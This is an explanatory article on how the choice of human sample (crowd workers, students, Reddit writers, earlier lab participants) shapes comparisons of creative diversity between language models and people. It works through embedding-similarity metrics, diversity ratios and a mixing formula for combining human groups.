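# How the choice of human sample affects comparisons of creative diversity between language models and people

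## What the comparison between models and people measures

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to a prompt. An open-ended prompt, such as "write a metaphor about time", has many acceptable answers. Researchers who give a model the same open-ended prompt repeatedly often find that its answers resemble each other, and many conclude that models are less diverse than people. This concerns researchers because many people now ask the same few models for ideas and drafts. If the models' answers are less varied than what those people would have come up with themselves, the range of ideas in circulation may shrink.

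Any finding that a language model is less diverse than people depends on a human pool, the group whose answers are compared with the model's. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), all six directly prompted models produced more uniform maths problems and essay feedback than the "human references", the problems and comments written by that study's human pool. On a common measure of similarity in meaning, the models' maths problems scored 41 to 112 per cent higher than the human ones. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also found models more uniform than humans, but its human pool was contributors to OpenAssistant2, a public collection of prompts and answers in many languages. Neither pool is a representative sample of humanity, and there is no reason to expect the two to be equally varied.

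In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that behavioural scientists kept basing claims about human psychology in general on samples from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They argued that people from these societies are often outliers among humans. The objection applies with some force to a measure of variety, because a sample from one kind of society leaves out any variation between societies.

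### One unusual answer or many different answers

Suppose four people each name an unusual use for a brick, and a model answers the same request four times. The people suggest building a wall, holding a door open, weighing down a tarpaulin and grinding the brick into red pigment. The model suggests pigment all four times. A judge, either a program or a person outside the human pool, scores each answer for unusualness from 1 to 5. The people's answers score 1, 2, 2 and 5, an average of 2.5, and the model's answers all score 5.

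The model scores much higher than people on individual originality, which is how unusual a judge finds one answer on its own. It scores lower on collective diversity, which is how much the answers of different people or separate model runs differ from one another. On that measure, the model produces one idea where people produce four. Both results are correct, but they matter in different situations. The model is the better choice for someone who wants a single clever use for a brick, but if a teacher's thirty pupils all ask it, the teacher will receive thirty essays about the same use, pigment.

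*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work finding that model-written creative content tends to be similar across outputs, even when individual outputs score high for creativity. The same set of model answers can therefore be more creative than people's answers and also less diverse, so evidence for one claim is not evidence against the other.

### The usual tasks and the usual measure

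The brick comes from the Alternative Uses Task (AUT), a creativity test in which test-takers list unusual uses for a common object. In the Divergent Association Task (DAT), they name ten nouns as unrelated to each other as possible, and the score is the average distance in meaning between the words. Psychologists use both tests to compare one person with another.

The DAT measures the spread of the words within one person's list. If a thousand people all submitted the same ten unrelated nouns, each would score well, but their collective diversity would be zero. Measuring collective diversity from DAT data requires comparing the lists with each other.

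Metaphors and short stories are closer to what people ask of models in practice. Readers can count the ideas in a set of metaphors by identifying each one's "vehicle", the thing to which the writer compares the topic. Stories can differ in many more ways. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) sorts them into nine genres, three styles and three tones, and also reports the conventional metric, which is calculated from text embeddings.

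An embedding is a list of numbers, often more than a thousand of them, that represents a text in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. One can picture each list as an arrow. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows *a* and *b*:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

A value of 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. In two dimensions, the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.8, which is an angle of about 37 degrees. To score a whole set of *n* answers, researchers compute the cosine for every pair and take the average:

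mean similarity = [2 / (*n*(*n* − 1))] × Σ cos(*eᵢ*, *eⱼ*), summed over all pairs with *i* < *j*

Fifty answers make 1,225 pairs, and a low mean similarity across those pairs counts as high collective diversity. Dividing a model's diversity by the human pool's gives a ratio, rho, which equals 1 when the two are equally diverse. The method requires little computation and works on any text, but it matches human readers' judgments only moderately. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.417 between embedding similarity and people's ratings of similarity in meaning.

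### Why similarity means little without people

One of the most influential studies of how similar language models' answers are contains no human answers. Jiang and colleagues took 26,070 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots, selected 100, and collected 50 answers per query from each of more than 70 models, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. Their main text covers 25 of the models. Within a single model, the average similarity of the answers to a prompt exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the averages ran from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same family returned word-for-word the same motto for a self-help page. When the prompt asked for a metaphor about time, Jiang and colleagues reported that 1,250 answers from 25 models fell into two clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

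People served only as judges in this study and wrote no answers themselves. Eighty-six participants from Prolific, a website that pays people for short online tasks, checked whether the prompts were open-ended. By majority vote, 89 per cent of them were, and in about a third of the judgements the participant thought that more than 20 reasonable answers existed. Other people supplied 31,250 ratings and preferences on answers that models had written. The study therefore provides evidence of how many answers people think possible, but not of how many different answers people would actually give, which could be a much smaller number.

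Without human answers to compare against, the study used pairs of model answers to *different* prompts as its baseline, and their similarity was between 0.1 and 0.2. Critics objected to this baseline in a September 2026 re-analysis, for which Jiang and colleagues had shared the answers of 43 models. Answers to the same prompt by any competent writers, human or machine, will be more similar than that because they stay on topic. A blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph about oxygen in the air share no subject, vocabulary or format, so almost any two answers about oxygen will look similar by comparison.

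As a harder test, the critics measured how similar two answers to the same prompt are when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. For 50 prompts, they grouped the answers' embeddings with a clustering program and took pairs from different groups. For another 15, they found pairs by having a language model read 100 answers per prompt and label the core idea of each. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.723 by the first method and 0.703 by the second, already close to the 0.8 that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence.

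| Pairs of answers to the same prompt | Similarity above 0.7 | Similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas, by clustering | 61% | 32% |
| Different ideas, by labels | 54% | 20% |
| All pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported them | 81% | 61.2% |

(The bottom row comes from a sampling method that its inventors designed to increase variety. The critics note that the figures for ordinary sampling are at least as high.)

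A similarity above 0.8 is thus weak evidence that two answers share an idea. Still, the original pairs exceed it two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs, as the critics acknowledge. Shared topic and wording explain much of the measured similarity, but not all of it.

The critics' recount of the time metaphors also supports both sides. Across 2,150 answers they found 144 distinct vehicles, many of them from one model that replied with brainstormed lists. Weaving appeared in only 3.3 per cent of the answers, so the description of two clusters was wrong. But the river appeared in 90.2 per cent, so the correction hardly makes the models look varied, and the critics do not claim that it does.

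Whether 90 per cent is a high rate of river metaphors depends on how often people use the same metaphor, which neither side knows. The river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, going back at least to Heraclitus. If nine in ten people also use it when asked without preparation, the models' answers match human habits, but if only three in ten do, the models' answers are less varied than people's. The critics tried to find out with a small set of crowdsourced answers to three prompts, but they excluded those answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

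The lack of a human pool also limits the re-analysis. Its different-idea pairs come from models, so any phrasing habits that models share would raise the floor and make the remainder look smaller than it is. The critics found that style alone added almost nothing to the similarity between answers to different prompts (0.111 within a model against 0.109 across models), but they could not rule out an effect within a topic. They conclude only that the published evidence fails to establish the "Artificial Hivemind", and leave open whether it is real.

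Jiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. In discussing their study's limitations, they acknowledge that the river-and-weaver pattern may be an oversimplification and that embeddings may miss some creative variation. One of their results bears on the objection. Model answers had an average similarity of 0.800 on prompts that at least one judge thought had more than 20 possible answers, compared with 0.837 on the remaining prompts. If the prompt caused most of the similarity, one might expect a bigger drop on looser prompts. This is suggestive at most, since even a loose prompt determines the topic and the language.

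Qiu and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by comparing models with themselves. They collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to each of 279 prompts, then compared the distance between answers from different models with the distance between answers from the same model. This holds prompt and topic constant. The average embedding distance was 0.176 between models and 0.101 within a model. They converted these into a score of 0.905, where 1 means two models differ no more than one model differs from itself and 0 means they differ as much as random pairs.

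The distance between models is about three quarters larger than the distance within one, even though the score makes them look nearly identical. The score is high because the formula still uses an undemanding baseline: the random pairs, at 0.895, mostly answer different prompts. Even if the score were perfect, people could be just as alike as the models.

Davey and colleagues added a human comparison by using prompts that people had already answered. They tested 23 models with public weights in 13 languages. In every language, answers from one model were more alike than answers from people. This held with three embedding programs and with a measure of word overlap that uses none. The finding therefore holds when human answers are added, but the human sample is limited. Each prompt had about three human answers, against 50 from each model, and ten of the 13 languages are European.

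That comparison also sets three answers by three different authors against 50 answers from one model. A person can't give 50 fresh replies to the same question, so the human figure mixes differences between authors with differences between answers, as Davey and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing different models with different people is fairer, and in their data the overall difference is in the same direction.

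The right comparison depends on the concern. If thirty pupils all consult one model, it is fair to compare the model's repeated answers with those of thirty separate pupils, however different the two samples are. Comparing several models with several people seems better for a claim about what a model is capable of.

In either case, researchers have to decide which people to ask. Many pay workers on crowd platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do short online tasks. Others ask students or their own colleagues. Studies of stories draw on hobby writers or professionals, and a smaller group of studies compares speakers of several languages, or people writing in their native language (L1) with people writing in one they learned later (L2).

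## How the make-up of a human pool enters the result

The choice of people affects these comparisons only through the average similarity of their answers. In *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, Azad and Baten (2026) give formulas for this dependence, which can be used to calculate how different the people would have to be to reverse a finding.

### Kappa, Delta and rho

Azad and Baten begin with a function *K* that takes two answers and returns a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers for closer answers. Their main version rescales cosine similarity:

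K = (1 + cos) / 2

Two unrelated answers, with a cosine of 0, get 0.5, and two identical ones get 1. The average of K over pairs of human answers is κ_human (kappa), and the average over pairs of answers from one model is κ_model. Azad and Baten then compare the averages by subtraction and by division:

Delta = max(0, κ_model − κ_human)

rho = (1 − κ_model) / (1 − κ_human)

Delta, or excess crowding, is how much more alike the model's answers are than people's. It is zero if the model is at least as varied as people. Rho is the model's diversity divided by people's, with diversity measured as 1 − κ. If κ averages 0.60 for people and 0.80 for the model, Delta is 0.20 and rho is 0.5. Delta is above zero exactly when rho is below 1, so a model that is less varied than people by one measure is also less varied by the other.

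Delta depends on the scale, though. Using plain cosine instead of K would double it but leave rho unchanged, because the factor of two cancels. The scale matters because Azad and Baten use Delta to estimate what a writer loses by relying on the same model as other writers. They set the loss at γ(1 − e^(−X·Delta)), where γ is the value the writer places on being distinctive and X is the number of other users. With the largest Delta they measured, 0.331, ten other users would remove 96 per cent of that value, which seems too much. The formula treats Delta as something like the chance of a clash with another user, an assumption that rho does not need. But Delta here is a difference in average closeness, and two slogans can be fairly close without being duplicates.

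Replacing one human pool with another on the same task changes only the denominator of rho. If the new pool is half as diverse, rho doubles for every model tested. The choice of pool can therefore change which models reach parity with people, but not which of two models is more varied.

### Three tasks with three pools

Azad and Baten tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, collecting 50 answers from each model to each prompt. They compared these with human answers to three kinds of task:

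- **Stories.** Members of a writing forum on Reddit, a discussion site, had posted 87 very short stories in reply to three prompts, one story per author. One prompt asked for a horror story of a hundred words or less, and another was about a parachute that fails to open.
- **Alternative uses.** On the AUT, 109 people gave 3,047 uses for a shoe, a button, a key, a wooden pencil and a car tyre.
- **Slogans.** Prolific workers in the United States, 95 of them, wrote 659 slogans for an imaginary new smartphone.

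The table gives rho for each combination, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Stories (Reddit authors) | Alternative uses (AUT participants) | Slogans (Prolific workers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.372 (0.338–0.408) | 0.526 (0.499–0.548) | 0.179 (0.096–0.275) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.485 (0.441–0.533) | 0.309 (0.277–0.340) | 0.673 (0.596–0.734) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.446 (0.406–0.490) | 0.645 (0.612–0.677) | 0.660 (0.562–0.746) |

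All nine ratios and the upper ends of their intervals are below 1. Azad and Baten calculated the intervals by repeatedly resampling the same human and model answers, though, so the intervals account for chance variation within each pool but not for differences between that pool and another.

The table cannot rank the pools by diversity, because the task changes whenever the pool does. Human answers had an average K of about 0.60 on both alternative uses and slogans, and about 0.70 on stories. The Reddit authors may look the least varied only because everyone who answers the parachute prompt writes about a parachute, whereas a slogan can be about anything a phone might do. The models' results also show that the task matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest ratio of the three models on stories and the lowest on alternative uses. A change of people could not reorder the models like this, since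 all three are compared with the same people within each task. To rank the pools, researchers would have to give both groups the same prompt under the same conditions.

The pools may also be more similar than their labels suggest. The AUT answers come from data that Baten, Bangash and colleagues (2024) collected for *AI Can Enhance Creativity in Social Networks*, a study with 420 participants, all recruited in the United States through Prolific. The 109 people are probably a subset of those participants, in which case two of the three pools consist of American Prolific workers.

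Incentives may affect the result as much as recruitment does. Baten and colleagues paid each participant $10, with a further $5 for the five people in each trial who had the most ideas that nobody else had submitted. They also told participants that such ideas would count towards their performance. This gave people a reason to avoid obvious answers. The researchers asked the models for an unusual use but did not mention other respondents. The AUT figure therefore describes people competing to be different, and the same people might repeat each other more without a bonus.

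### Mixing two groups of people

Most human pools leave out most kinds of people. Adding the missing people can raise or lower the measured diversity, and a short derivation shows when each happens.

Let the distance between two answers be 1 − cos, and let *D* be the average distance between two answers drawn at random from a group. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), a mathematical treatment of such measures, gives the general name for this quantity, Rao's quadratic entropy, after the statistician who studied it. Ecologists use it to describe communities of species. Now suppose a population consists of group A, with share *w*, and group B, with share 1 − *w*. Two random answers both come from A with probability w², both from B with probability (1 − w)², and one from each with probability 2w(1 − w). The diversity of the mixture is therefore

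D_mix = w²·D_A + (1 − w)²·D_B + 2w(1 − w)·D_AB

where D_AB is the average distance between an answer from A and an answer from B.

Averaging all the embeddings in a group gives its mean, μ, which one can think of as the group's typical answer. If every embedding has length 1, then D_A = 1 − |μ_A|² and D_AB = 1 − μ_A·μ_B. Let *d* be the distance between the two means. Expanding its square gives

d² = |μ_A|² + |μ_B|² − 2μ_A·μ_B = 2D_AB − D_A − D_B

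and so D_AB = (D_A + D_B + d²) / 2. Putting this into the first formula and collecting terms leaves

D_mix = w·D_A + (1 − w)·D_B + w(1 − w)·d²

The first two terms are the average of the groups' own diversities. The last term adds the diversity that comes from differences between the groups. It is at most a quarter of d², which it reaches when the groups have equal shares.

Take two groups of equal size with D_A = 0.50, D_B = 0.56 and d² = 0.14. Their average is 0.53 and the bonus is 0.035, so the mixture has a diversity of 0.565, slightly more than either group alone. If the two groups' typical answers were practically the same, d² would be close to 0 and the mixture would come to 0.53. That is less than group B had by itself, so adding more people would have lowered the measured diversity. (With embeddings of length 1, d² can't be exactly 0 here, because groups with identical means must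 be equally diverse. The smallest possible value is about 0.002, which makes no difference to two decimal places.)

This bonus can be large in real data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity to split up the diversity in its own sample of model answers. For metaphors about time, with 50 from each of 15 models, the average diversity within a model was 0.144, and the diversity of all 750 answers together was 0.301. Differences between models thus supplied 0.157, just over half of the total. Across the twelve topics tested, that share ranged from 36 to 52 per cent, so sampling a single model would have missed a good part of the diversity.

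Those groups are models, and the figures don't carry over to people. For human groups, d² depends on which groups are compared. It may well be large between speakers of different languages, and it is probably small between two batches of workers from the same website.

### When a narrow pool gives a lower bound

A common defence of a narrow human pool is that it makes the test conservative. People in general must be more varied than 95 American crowd workers, the argument goes, so a model that is less varied than the workers must be less varied than people in general. The mixing formula shows what this argument assumes. If researchers sample only group A, their figure is no higher than the diversity of the whole population as long as

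D_A − D_B ≤ w·d²

where *w* is group A's share of the population. If the missing people are at least as varied as those in the sample, the left side is zero or negative and the condition always holds. If the missing people are less varied, the difference between the groups has to make up for it.

The example above gives these results, with the last row using unequal shares:

| Group sampled | Its share of the population | d² | Measured diversity | Diversity of the whole population |
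|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.565 |
| B | 50% | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.565 |
| B | 50% | near 0 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| B | 10% | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.519 |

In the last row, the groups differ as much as in the first two, but the narrow sample still overstates human diversity. The sampled group is a tenth of the population, so its difference from everyone else adds little to overall diversity. This is the usual situation, because any pool researchers can recruit is a small fraction of humanity. Human diversity then depends mainly on how varied everyone else's answers are.

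With more than two groups, the same algebra gives the total diversity as the weighted average of the groups' diversities plus the spread of their means, so the total is never below the average. A group no more varied than that average therefore gives a lower bound on the total. Most ordinary samples probably qualify, because "everyone else" includes so many languages and ways of life. The exceptions are likely to be groups that researchers select for inventiveness, or pay to be original, as Baten and colleagues did.

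If a pool's diversity is a lower bound on that of the wider population, a model that falls below the pool also falls below the population. A model that matches or beats the pool may still be less diverse than the population. If the pool is unusually inventive, matching it is impressive, but falling short may only mean that the people were exceptional.

### One answer from each person

Ten slogans by one person, like slogans from a group, vary around a typical slogan. If five people write ten slogans each, the 50 slogans form 1,225 pairs, and in 225 of them both slogans are by the same person. These pairs measure how much one person's slogans vary, not how much people differ from each other.

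The resulting error can go in either direction. The human pool looks more uniform if someone keeps reworking one theme, and more varied if people try not to repeat themselves. Baten and colleagues asked for ideas that differed from each other. Prolific writers also have too much influence. The average participant in the slogan study wrote about seven slogans, so someone who wrote 20 would have nearly three times the average influence. Fifty slogans by five people are also evidence about only five people, so their average can look more precise than it is.

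Azad and Baten avoid this by first drawing a participant at random and then drawing one of that participant's answers. The Reddit writers each wrote one story, so sampling their stories did not require this step.

Even when one answer is drawn per person, the result may depend on which answer is drawn. The slogan writers had three minutes, had to produce at least three slogans and were encouraged to write as many as they could. The models wrote one slogan per request. A randomly drawn human slogan may therefore be someone's fifth attempt, whereas every model slogan is in effect a first attempt. Baten and colleagues describe a long-standing theory that people use up obvious ideas before reaching remote ones. If that happened here, the human figure is higher, and rho lower, than if each person had written only one slogan. Repeating the calculation with each person's first answer would test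 this.

### How many answers are enough

The expected value of average similarity is the same for 20 answers as for 2,000, though a larger sample gives a steadier estimate. This holds as long as researchers don't pair each answer with itself, because the distance in such a pair is always zero. Including these pairs lowers the measured diversity by 1/*n* of its value, where *n* is the number of answers. The loss is 2 per cent with 50 answers, but it would be a third with three, the usual number of human answers per prompt in the multilingual comparison by Davey and colleagues.

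Azad and Baten drew random subsets of increasing size to check how stable their estimates were. Going from 40 to 50 model answers changed the average K by at most about 0.1 per cent. The human figure for stories changed more, by 2 per cent between 25 and 35 stories, probably because only one of the three prompts has 35 stories and the others drop out of the average. These checks test precision, not how representative the sample is, so adding a thousand workers of the same kind would make the slogan figure more precise but no more representative.

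The number of distinct ideas keeps rising as more people answer. *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) describes AUT data from 109 people, whose answers two annotators sorted into distinct uses. One annotator found an average of about 400 uses per object and the other about 231, but both found a few very common uses and many rare ones. Each additional person tends to add fewer new ideas. In the study by Baten and colleagues, participants made a second attempt after seeing other people's ideas. A straight line fitted to the results of that attempt estimates that the first person in a group adds about 3.6 new ideas per object and the eighteenth about 1.4.

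A raw count of distinct ideas would therefore favour the answers of 109 people over 50 model answers even if both sets were equally varied. Ecologists correct for the same problem, when counting species in samples of different sizes, with a method called rarefaction. Here it means drawing 50 answers at random from the larger set, counting the distinct ideas, repeating this many times and averaging the counts.

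Rarefaction makes the comparison fair at the chosen sample size, but which group appears more diverse can depend on that size. Suppose one group has ten ideas, all equally common. In another group, half of the answers express the same idea and the rest are all unique. In a sample of ten answers, the first group shows about 6.5 distinct ideas and the second about 6. In a sample of 100, the first shows 10 and the second about 51. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025), which compares models on 32 answers per prompt, similarly cautions that some kinds of model might run out of new answers sooner than others in larger samples.

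### How different would the people have to be?

For slogans, the published numbers are enough to work out the tipping point, the human similarity at which the model would reach parity. When rho is below 1, the definitions imply that Delta = (1 − rho)(1 − κ_human). GPT-5.4 had a rho of 0.179 and a Delta of 0.331, so

1 − κ_human = 0.331 / 0.821 ≈ 0.40

This makes κ_human about 0.60 and κ_model about 0.93. Converting back with cos = 2K − 1 gives an average cosine similarity of about 0.19 between people's slogans and about 0.86 between the model's. For GPT-5.4 to reach parity, human similarity would have to rise to 0.86, or to about 0.78 if rho were at the top of its interval, 0.275.

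No plausible change of human pool seems likely to make people's slogans less varied than GPT-5.4's, and a worst case worked out with the mixing formula supports this. Suppose that 18 per cent of a population write slogans as varied as these workers' and everybody else writes the same slogan, word for word. The mixture would still have at least 18 per cent of the workers' diversity, which equals the diversity of GPT-5.4's output.

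A human pool has to lose a fraction 1 − rho of its diversity before the model reaches parity. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on alternative uses, that is a little over a third, a large but conceivable loss. The required loss also depends on what counts as similar. When Azad and Baten had a language model sort the alternative uses into concepts, and counted two answers as alike only if they expressed the same use, the ratios rose to 0.715 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.866 for GPT-5.4 and 0.938 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On this measure, Gemini would reach parity if the chance of two people naming the same use rose by about six percentage points. Removing the bonus for original ideas might have an effect of that size. The results for stories are less fragile, with ratios between 0.509 and 0.594 when one-sentence plot summaries replaced the full texts.

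Changing the models' instructions affected the slogan result much more than any likely change of people would. Azad and Baten told the models to write as people with various personalities, using 32 profiles that combined high and low levels of five traits. In the mixing formula, each profile is a group, and the differences between profiles add to the total. Rho rose in eight of the nine combinations and barely moved in the other, GPT-5.4 on alternative uses. For slogans, it rose from 0.179 to 0.927 for GPT-5.4, and from 0.673 to 0.960 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with an interval that included parity. To reverse the finding, the human pool would have to lose four fifths of its diversity at 0.179, but only 7 per cent at 0.927 or 4 per cent at 0.960, and two groups of people could easily differ by that much.

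## Workers on online crowd platforms

Many studies that compare people with language models recruit their human participants through Prolific, a crowd platform founded in 2014. Speed is probably one reason, since Prolific says the average data set takes less than two hours to complete.

### Who answers

Prolific reports more than 200,000 active participants in at least 38 countries in one count. Its *Get authentic data for your research in hours, not weeks*, which was online in early 2026, lists more than 300,000.

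Prolific set out to free researchers from dependence on students and WEIRD samples, as Times Higher Education's *The Oxford student side hustle reshaping social science research* reports. Its recruitment methods may have limited its success in doing so. Most participants hear of the platform by word of mouth, including on social media. In its early years, Prolific also distributed flyers on university campuses and paid participants small sums for referring friends. People who join through friends and online forums are likely to resemble existing participants.

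A platform with a broad membership can still supply a narrow pool, because researchers choose who may take part. Prolific offers more than 300 filters. In Azad and Baten's comparison, for example, all the slogan writers lived in the United States. A language filter excludes everyone who doesn't speak the study's language, which also removes any differences between language groups (d² in the mixing formula).

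Some researchers also require a high approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that other researchers accepted. This should remove careless workers, whose answers might be random or all alike. It may also favour people who are good at guessing what a researcher wants. It isn't obvious whether the filter raises or lowers diversity.

Many workers probably have a lot of practice at taking tests. Prolific reports more than 700 new studies a day, or about 255,000 a year. If the average study had 100 participants, which is only a guess, each person on the platform would complete roughly 85 to 130 studies a year on average. Even if studies were much smaller, many workers would still take part often. Some will have done the Alternative Uses Task before, and may think of unusual uses sooner than a newcomer would.

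Every crowd-platform comparison described below used Prolific. Amazon Mechanical Turk has its own membership, so these results may not carry over to its workers.

### How often comparisons rest on paid workers

Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, list eight peer-reviewed comparisons of people and models on creativity tests. Four used paid Prolific workers, three used students, and the eighth compared ChatGPT with a large existing set of DAT results. Domanti and colleagues count the use of Prolific workers among the main limitations of those four studies.

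The share of workers is higher still if one counts people instead of studies. The four Prolific studies had 763 participants between them, against 86 students in the other three, so about nine in ten were paid workers. (Two of the Prolific studies report 256 participants each. If these were the same people, the share would be about 85 per cent.)

One of the four appears to be *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (Koivisto and Grassini, 2023), which compared 256 people with three chatbots on the AUT. The chatbots did better on average, but the best human ideas matched or exceeded theirs. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) compared 151 people with GPT-4 on the AUT, the DAT and a test that asks what would follow from an imaginary event. GPT-4's answers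 were more original and more detailed, even after the researchers controlled for how many answers each side gave.

These results fit the wider literature. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, Huang, Liu and Yang (2026) reviewed work up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations.

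All of this concerns individual performance. Domanti and colleagues do not list a measure of how much answers differed between participants for any of the eight studies.

### Different models against different workers

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) measured individual originality and collective diversity. The journal *PNAS Nexus* published a later version in March 2026 as *Large language models are homogeneously creative*, with the same main finding. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested the creativity of AI models* that the later version has the same numbers of people and models. The detailed figures below come from the January 2025 preprint.

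Wenger and Kenett recruited 114 people through Prolific, requiring fluent English and an approval rate above 95%. They removed 12 as possible bots because they failed attention checks or finished in under five minutes. The remaining 102 took 19 minutes on average and earned $15 an hour. The preprint mentions no bonus for original ideas, unlike the AUT study by Baten and colleagues, so these workers had less reason to compete on originality.

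Just over half of the participants were under 35, and only 5 per cent were 55 or older. Women made up 51 per cent of the sample, white participants 53 per cent and Black participants 28 per cent. The preprint does not give participants' countries, education or native languages. Because they needed only to be fluent in English, some may have been writing in a second language.

The participants took the DAT, the AUT and a third test, Forward Flow. On the AUT, they listed up to ten creative uses for each of five objects: a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they started with a word such as "snow" and wrote down the next word that came to mind, then the word that followed from that one, and so on for up to 20 words. Wenger and Kenett chose these tests over stories because shared habits of style could make models' answers look alike even when the ideas differ,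 and short lists leave less room for those habits.

They gave the same tests to 22 models. Models from one developer may resemble each other for reasons that don't apply to models in general, so the main comparison is between the 102 people and seven models, each from a different developer.

Wenger and Kenett measured collective diversity by joining each respondent's answers to a prompt into one text and averaging the embedding distances between these texts. Their originality scores also use distances, but between the words in one respondent's list, or between an object and a use suggested for it. The last column below gives rho.

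| Test | Individual originality, models | Individual originality, people | Distance between models | Distance between people | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUT | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 | 0.62 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 | 0.64 |
| DAT | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 | 0.81 |

The models were slightly more original than people on the AUT, clearly more original on the DAT and less original on Forward Flow. As a group, they were less varied than people on all three tests, by 2.2 standard deviations on the AUT, 2.0 on Forward Flow and 1.4 on the DAT. Wenger and Kenett use the convention that a gap of 0.8 or more is large.

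The preprint also reports extremely small p-values, but these exaggerate the strength of the evidence because the pairs of models are not independent. Each of the seven models appears in six of the 21 pairs, so a single unusual model would affect all six.

Part of the AUT gap may come from the instructions. Wenger and Kenett asked people for *creative* uses of an object but asked models only for uses. When they told the models to be as novel, original and bold as possible, the average distance between models rose from 0.459 to 0.576, still below the human average of 0.738. Rho, the ratio of the model figure to the human one, rose from 0.62 to 0.78.

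The form of the answers also affects the gap. When Wenger and Kenett kept only one-word uses, the averages were 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, a rho of 0.83. They did not combine this restriction with the bolder instructions, and doing so might have narrowed the gap further.

Their controls also leave out the number of uses each respondent listed. Suppose everyone picks at random from the same 20 uses. Two respondents who list ten each will share five on average, or half of their lists. Two who list three each will share 0.45 on average, or 15 per cent of their lists. The short lists look more varied even though everyone draws on the same ideas. If models usually filled all ten places and people often stopped early, list length would account for some of the measured difference between them.

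The DAT largely avoids these problems because people and models follow nearly identical instructions and all list ten words. Its rho of 0.81 is close to the adjusted AUT figures, so a gap of about a fifth seems a safer estimate than the 38 per cent implied by the unadjusted ones. On Forward Flow, however, the gap is still over a third.

The models in this study are now old, but newer ones do not seem to be more varied. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026), which Wenger co-wrote, compared 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. On the AUT, the average distance between models from different companies fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. Patel and colleagues did not collect human answers, so they can't show that the gap between models and people has widened, as it would have if people's answers had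 stayed as varied as before.

### Replacing the workers with earlier participants

Wenger and Kenett worried that some workers might have used language models to write their answers, which could make the human pool look less varied. They therefore repeated the human side of the comparison with public data from in-person tests that other researchers had run before about 2022. These samples had 92 people for the AUT, 146 for Forward Flow and 141 for the DAT.

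The earlier participants scored higher than the Prolific workers on individual originality on all three tests. The Prolific workers had higher collective diversity on Forward Flow and the DAT, but lower on the AUT.

The preprint is inconsistent about the AUT result. One sentence describes the workers as equally or more varied on both the AUT and Forward Flow, but the next paragraph and the figure caption describe them as slightly less varied on the AUT. The caption is more likely to be right because it includes the test statistic.

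On the AUT, then, replacing the workers makes the human pool more varied and puts the models further behind. Only the other two tests could threaten the finding, because there the replacement makes people less varied. The preprint gives no averages for the earlier participants, but the size of the change can be estimated from the reported *t* values. For two groups with *n₁* and *n₂* pairs, the difference in standard deviations is approximately

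*d* ≈ *t* × √(1/*n₁* + 1/*n₂*)

On the DAT, 102 workers form 5,151 pairs and 141 earlier participants form 9,870, so the reported *t* of 19.6 gives a difference of about 0.34. The degrees of freedom in the preprint suggest that Wenger and Kenett counted each pair twice, once in each direction, which would lower the estimate to 0.24. The gap between workers and models was 1.4, so changing the pool narrows it by between a sixth and a quarter. Rho, defined earlier, would rise from 0.81 to about 0.84 or 0.85.

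On Forward Flow, the same method gives a change of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, while the gap between the models and people is 2.0. The number of pairs is less certain here, but the change would have to be about ten times larger for the models to match people.

Individual originality is more sensitive to the choice of people. On the DAT, the models led the workers by 0.77 standard deviations, but the earlier participants scored about 0.43 standard deviations higher than the workers. Comparing the models with the earlier participants instead therefore removes more than half of the lead. On the AUT, the models led by only 0.1 standard deviations, so a pool of people who scored slightly higher could erase the lead.

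*Deep Associations, High Creativity* (2025) also found that whether models are as original as people depends on which people are tested. It compared models with two groups of Americans on word association tests. The highest-ranked models did about as well as a demographically representative sample of adults, but professional actors did better than both.

The DAT results also show that one human sample can be more original than another but less diverse. The earlier participants named words that were less related to one another than the workers' words were, but their lists were more similar from person to person. This may be because people who try hard to find unrelated words settle on the same strategies, such as naming an animal, then a tool, then an abstract idea.

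The changes of pool are direct evidence that the gap in collective diversity is not specific to these 102 workers. However, there were only three changes, on three tests, and both pools answered in English.

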